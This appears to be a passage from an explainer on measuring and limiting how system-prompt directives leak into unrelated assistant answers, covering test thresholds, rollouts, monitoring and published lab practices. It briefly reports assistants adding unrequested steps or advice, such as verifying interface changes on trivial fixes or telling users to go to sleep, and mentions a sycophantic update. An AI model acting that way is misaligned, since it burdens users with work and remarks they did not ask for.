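| Answers that shift towards one side | 1 point | 0.1 points |
| Drop in unrelated task scores, beyond the placebo | 1 point | 1 point |

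Political subjects need stricter limits because even a small leak could be large compared with the bias already present. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) estimates from live traffic that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show any sign of political bias. A limit of 0.3 points would allow at least 30 times as many affected answers, though the comparison is rough because a mention isn't necessarily biased. Confirming a limit of 0.01% takes about 30,000 answers without a single mention. A company that can't test that many should keep political directives out of a general assistant's prompt.

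Some published limits are too loose to be much use. xAI's safety framework (xAI, 2025) allowed a model to be released only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and was dishonest in less than half of its answers on an honesty test called MASK. The honesty limit would have allowed a model that lied in 49% of its answers. The June 2026 version (xAI, 2026) has no such numbers.

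The rule should also name who can override it, and that person shouldn't be the directive's author. For Claude Code, a designated owner must approve each change to the system prompt. After OpenAI's experience with sycophancy, it seems wise to make blocking a release easier than forcing one through. A tester with a specific worry could be allowed to delay the release for more tests, while overriding a failed test would need a written reason and an expiry date.

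The written record should contain the complete system prompt, the model version and settings, the test conversations, the scoring rules, the results for each group, and the name of whoever made the decision. Software can then check that the prompt in the product is the one that passed. This would help with failures like Grok's antisemitic remarks in July 2025. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI's explanation that an update had accidentally brought back "deprecated instructions", which stayed live for 16 hours. A leakage test of the intended prompt would have missed them. xAI found the lines responsible only afterwards, by experimenting with the instructions. One line, quoted by Willison (2025), told Grok to reflect the "tone, context and language" of the post it was answering.

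### A fail, an unclear result and a pass

Suppose the developers of the household assistant test their directive on 15,000 off-topic conversations: 2,000 near, 3,000 middle and 10,000 far. It fails, so they reword it: "If the user is choosing, replacing or paying for heating in their own home, mention that a government grant can help pay for a heat pump." They then test the new version on fresh conversations. The results are invented, with leakage in percentage points and confidence intervals in brackets:

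| Version | Heating answers that mention the grant | Leakage, near group | Leakage, weighted by traffic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 4.0 (3.1 to 4.9) | 0.42 (0.31 to 0.53) | Fail |
| Reworded, first test | 91% | 1.3 (0.7 to 1.9) | 0.21 (0.12 to 0.31) | Unclear |
| Reworded, with 15,000 more conversations | 91% | 1.2 (0.8 to 1.6) | 0.19 (0.12 to 0.25) | Pass |

The intervals for the weighted figures come from the standard errors of the three groups:

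standard error = √(sum over the groups of (traffic share × standard error in that group)²)

The original directive clearly fails because both of its intervals lie entirely above their limits of 2 and 0.3 points. The first test of the reworded version is inconclusive because its interval for the weighted figure includes the 0.3-point limit.

An unclear result shouldn't count as a pass. The release rule can allow testers to extend the test once, by a fixed number of conversations, but if they keep adding conversations until the directive passes, they will sometimes approve a bad one by luck. Because one extension gives a directive two chances to pass, the intervals use 1.96 standard errors on each side instead of the 1.645 used for a single test. This keeps the total risk of passing an unacceptable directive at about 5% or less.

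### What to do with a directive that fails

Rewording is the easiest remedy because it needs only a new sentence and a new test, but it usually loses some of the intended effect. Here, 4 in 100 heating answers no longer mention the grant, perhaps because the users complained about slow radiators without saying they wanted to replace anything.

In the interview *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar gave practical advice on wording instructions. Wu said her team had found instructions that were right about 90% of the time, but the model reads them every time. One told Claude to verify every user interface change, even when the user only wanted a quick text fix. Shihipar said the team now writes fewer "do not do this" instructions and gives more context instead. Claude follows prohibitions very strongly and gets confused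 when they conflict with a user's later request.

Under this advice, the heat-pump directive should describe the users it is for, as the reworded version does, and not end with "never mention the grant in other conversations". Neither source presented figures on leakage, so a developer should treat this as a suggestion to test.

The team also cut Claude Code's system prompt by 80% for its newest models, such as Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, but kept the full prompt for older models. Removing examples helped because the newer models' own ideas were more creative. Willison points out that OpenAI gives similar advice for GPT-5.6. In a sample of OpenAI's internal tests on programming tasks, shorter prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% and reduced token use by 41–66%.

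A shorter prompt has fewer lines that could leak or combine badly. But if the household assistant's prompt shrinks from 4,000 words to 800, the heat-pump directive makes up a larger share of it and needs another test, even if its wording hasn't changed.

If rewording isn't enough, the developers can have a classifier read each conversation and insert the directive only when the subject is home heating, so that most unrelated conversations, such as those about soup recipes, never include it. As an invented example, suppose the classifier recognises 92% of heating questions and wrongly inserts the directive in 20% of near conversations, but never in the middle or far groups. If the original directive leaks in 8% of the near conversations where it is inserted, leakage is 1.6 points in the near group and 0.08 points overall. The share of heating answers that mention the grant falls from 95% to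 about 88%, because the classifier misses some heating questions. PersistBench's similarity filter showed that this kind of loss can be severe when the threshold is too strict.

The developers also have to build, test and maintain the classifier. It adds a little delay, and changing the prompt partway through a conversation can prevent the server from reusing earlier processing, which makes answers more expensive. The developers must also decide whether the directive stays in the prompt after a user changes the subject, for example from boilers to soup.

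OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short notes about earlier signs of danger, such as suicidal thoughts, which ChatGPT uses only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI checked whether the notes made ordinary conversations worse and found that users had no meaningful preference between answers with and without them. This check is sensible, but it could miss rare cases where a note affects an unrelated conversation in a way most users would ignore.

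The third remedy is to drop the directive. This removes the leak completely but also loses the intended effect, so the share of heating answers that mention the grant goes back to 12%. That may not be much of a loss for the heat-pump grant, because the company could put a link to the scheme beside the chat window, which would keep it out of unrelated answers such as recipes.

Retraining is the last option because it is slow and expensive, and trained habits can leak too. It makes sense when the company badly needs the behaviour and no prompt produces it reliably. If training caused the leak, the developers may have to retrain the model or return to an earlier version. Until then, a line in the system prompt can limit the damage, as it did with OpenAI's goblins and briefly with its sycophantic update.

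### Releasing in stages

Even an instruction that passes the tests should go to a small share of users first, because real conversations differ from the test set. The first users are often the company's own staff, but they are an unusual group and sometimes run a different version of the product.

A stage has to last long enough for the developers to detect the leaks that matter. Suppose the household assistant has a million off-topic conversations a day, and the developers give the directive to a random 1% of users and compare them with another 1% who don't have it. Each group produces about 10,000 off-topic conversations a day. Detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about 23,500 conversations per group, so the stage should last at least three days. A full week would be better, since people ask different things at weekends. If all goes well, the developers can move to 10% of users and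 then to everyone else.

The comparison group should keep the old prompt after the full release. If a cold snap doubles the number of questions about draughts, mentions of heat pumps will rise in both groups, and only the difference between them is due to the directive. Assigning each user to one group, rather than assigning each conversation separately, prevents answers written with the directive from influencing later comparison conversations through the assistant's memory.

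The developers should also calculate mention rates separately for each product, setting and model version. A leak of 4 points in a setting that produces 2.5% of responses, as OpenAI's Nerdy personality did, raises the overall rate by only 0.1 points. Separate rates and a dated log of every change also make it easier to separate the effects of several changes released at about the same time, as in the Claude Code case.

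### Alarms for rare subjects

Some subjects are so rare or so harmful that an average is of little use, so each needs its own alarm that compares the day's count with the usual one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a certain conspiracy theory normally comes up in 4 answers a day. If the mentions are independent, a count of 10 or more will occur by chance about once every four months, which is a tolerable rate of false alarms. But a company that watches 100 such subjects would get a false alarm nearly every day. Raising the threshold to 13 reduces this to about one every five weeks. The company should count users rather than answers, because one person interested in the theory can produce a dozen mentions in an afternoon.

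Changes in the scoring can also look like changes in the model. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.05% show signs of suicidal thoughts. OpenAI warns that for such rare events, small differences in measurement can greatly change the reported numbers. When a company replaces its judge model, it should therefore run the old and new judges side by side for a while. OpenAI also continues to test its models on deliberately difficult conversations, because live traffic contains too few relevant cases to rely on alone.

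Alarms catch only the subjects that someone has listed. To find the others, developers can compare how often each word appears in answers with and without the change, then look at the words that increased most. OpenAI might have noticed "goblin" earlier this way.

### Asking the same questions every day

Live traffic changes from day to day, so it helps to ask a fixed set of questions regularly as well. In the largest example, *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) questioned 12 models almost daily from 23 July to 12 November 2024. They collected more than 16 million answers (Kulp, 2025, *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*) and spent about $33,500, not counting donated credits.

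The researchers wrote 573 questions about the election and asked each one in 22 ways, once as written and 21 times with an added phrase such as "I am a Democrat" or "Explain your reasoning." For 158 of the questions, such as when the election would take place, the answers shouldn't have depended on the campaign. The other 415 were about things that could change, such as the candidates' prospects. Every week the researchers also asked 32 unrelated control questions from standard tests of mathematics, medicine and general knowledge.

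Cen and colleagues looked for changes over time by converting each answer into an embedding and measuring its distance from the average embedding for that question and model. A lasting jump in this distance suggests that the system has changed. They found three jumps, on 3 September, 24 September and 2 October. Only the last had a known cause, an update to GPT-4o. The differences were small but consistent. After 3 September, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to begin with an apology when it declined to predict the vote.

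The September 3 jump appeared in several models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, but not in Google's Gemini. It is odd for two competitors to change their models on the same day, and the researchers were using a fixed, dated version of Claude. A change in the researchers' own software might explain the jump better, though they don't report one. A company that monitors its assistant this way should include a model it knows hasn't changed. If that model's answers jump too, the fault is probably in the test.

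The added phrases affected every model. Gemini 1.0 Pro was generally the most sensitive to them and GPT-4 the least, while GPT-4o reacted most strongly to a user's party. When asked about healthcare as a political issue, Claude 3.5 Sonnet covered similar topics for everyone but changed the emphasis. It began with the Democrats' goals when the user was a Democrat and listed Republican priorities when the user was a Republican. Some of the measured distance is noise, since answers also varied from day to day at temperature 0.

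These models are long out of date, and the researchers queried them through programming interfaces, without the system prompts that chatbot users get. A leakage test would also need longer answers and more questions. Cen and colleagues cut off answers after 128 tokens, which would remove many closing remarks about a grant, and their 32 unrelated questions would be far too few to detect a rare leak, even over 16 weeks. The household assistant's developers could instead ask the finished product 1,000 off-topic questions every week, some beginning with "I own my home" or "I rent", and keep the full answers.

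### What laboratories publish

Laboratories publish more about the wording of their prompts than about how they test them, and even the published wording is incomplete. Anthropic publishes the prompts for its chat products but not for Claude Code, so Willison uses software to intercept those. According to *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (Chan, 2026), companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to including the system prompt in their model reports, which go to the EU's AI Office.

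Tech Policy Press' *Making AI safe requires more than constraining its instructions* argues that developers who publish a prompt should also provide evidence of how reliably it produces particular behaviours, and retest it after every update. Announcements can be much vaguer. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality*, OpenAI promised a more measured tone and clearer answers when it updated GPT-5.2 Instant in February 2026, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the update was "Not a huge change".

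In July 2025, xAI told Grok 4 not to base its answers on Elon Musk's stated beliefs. It published the new wording on GitHub, as it had promised to do for prompt changes, and said it was monitoring the results (Willison, 2025). The new instruction names Musk, so it needs its own leakage test. xAI's 2026 framework counts system prompts among its safeguards. Its examples of events that may trigger new tests include a new model version and a serious incident, but don't specifically include a prompt change.

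Anthropic's promise to test every change to Claude Code's prompt is much more specific. But when Willison asked whether the team could be completely confident that a new prompt was better, Wu said no. The team mainly tests whether Claude completes programming tasks. It is also adding tests for habits that annoy users, such as telling them it's time to go to sleep, which resembles a leak because the users hadn't asked about sleep. Wu said the team adds these tests as complaints come in, and that they don't yet cover everything.
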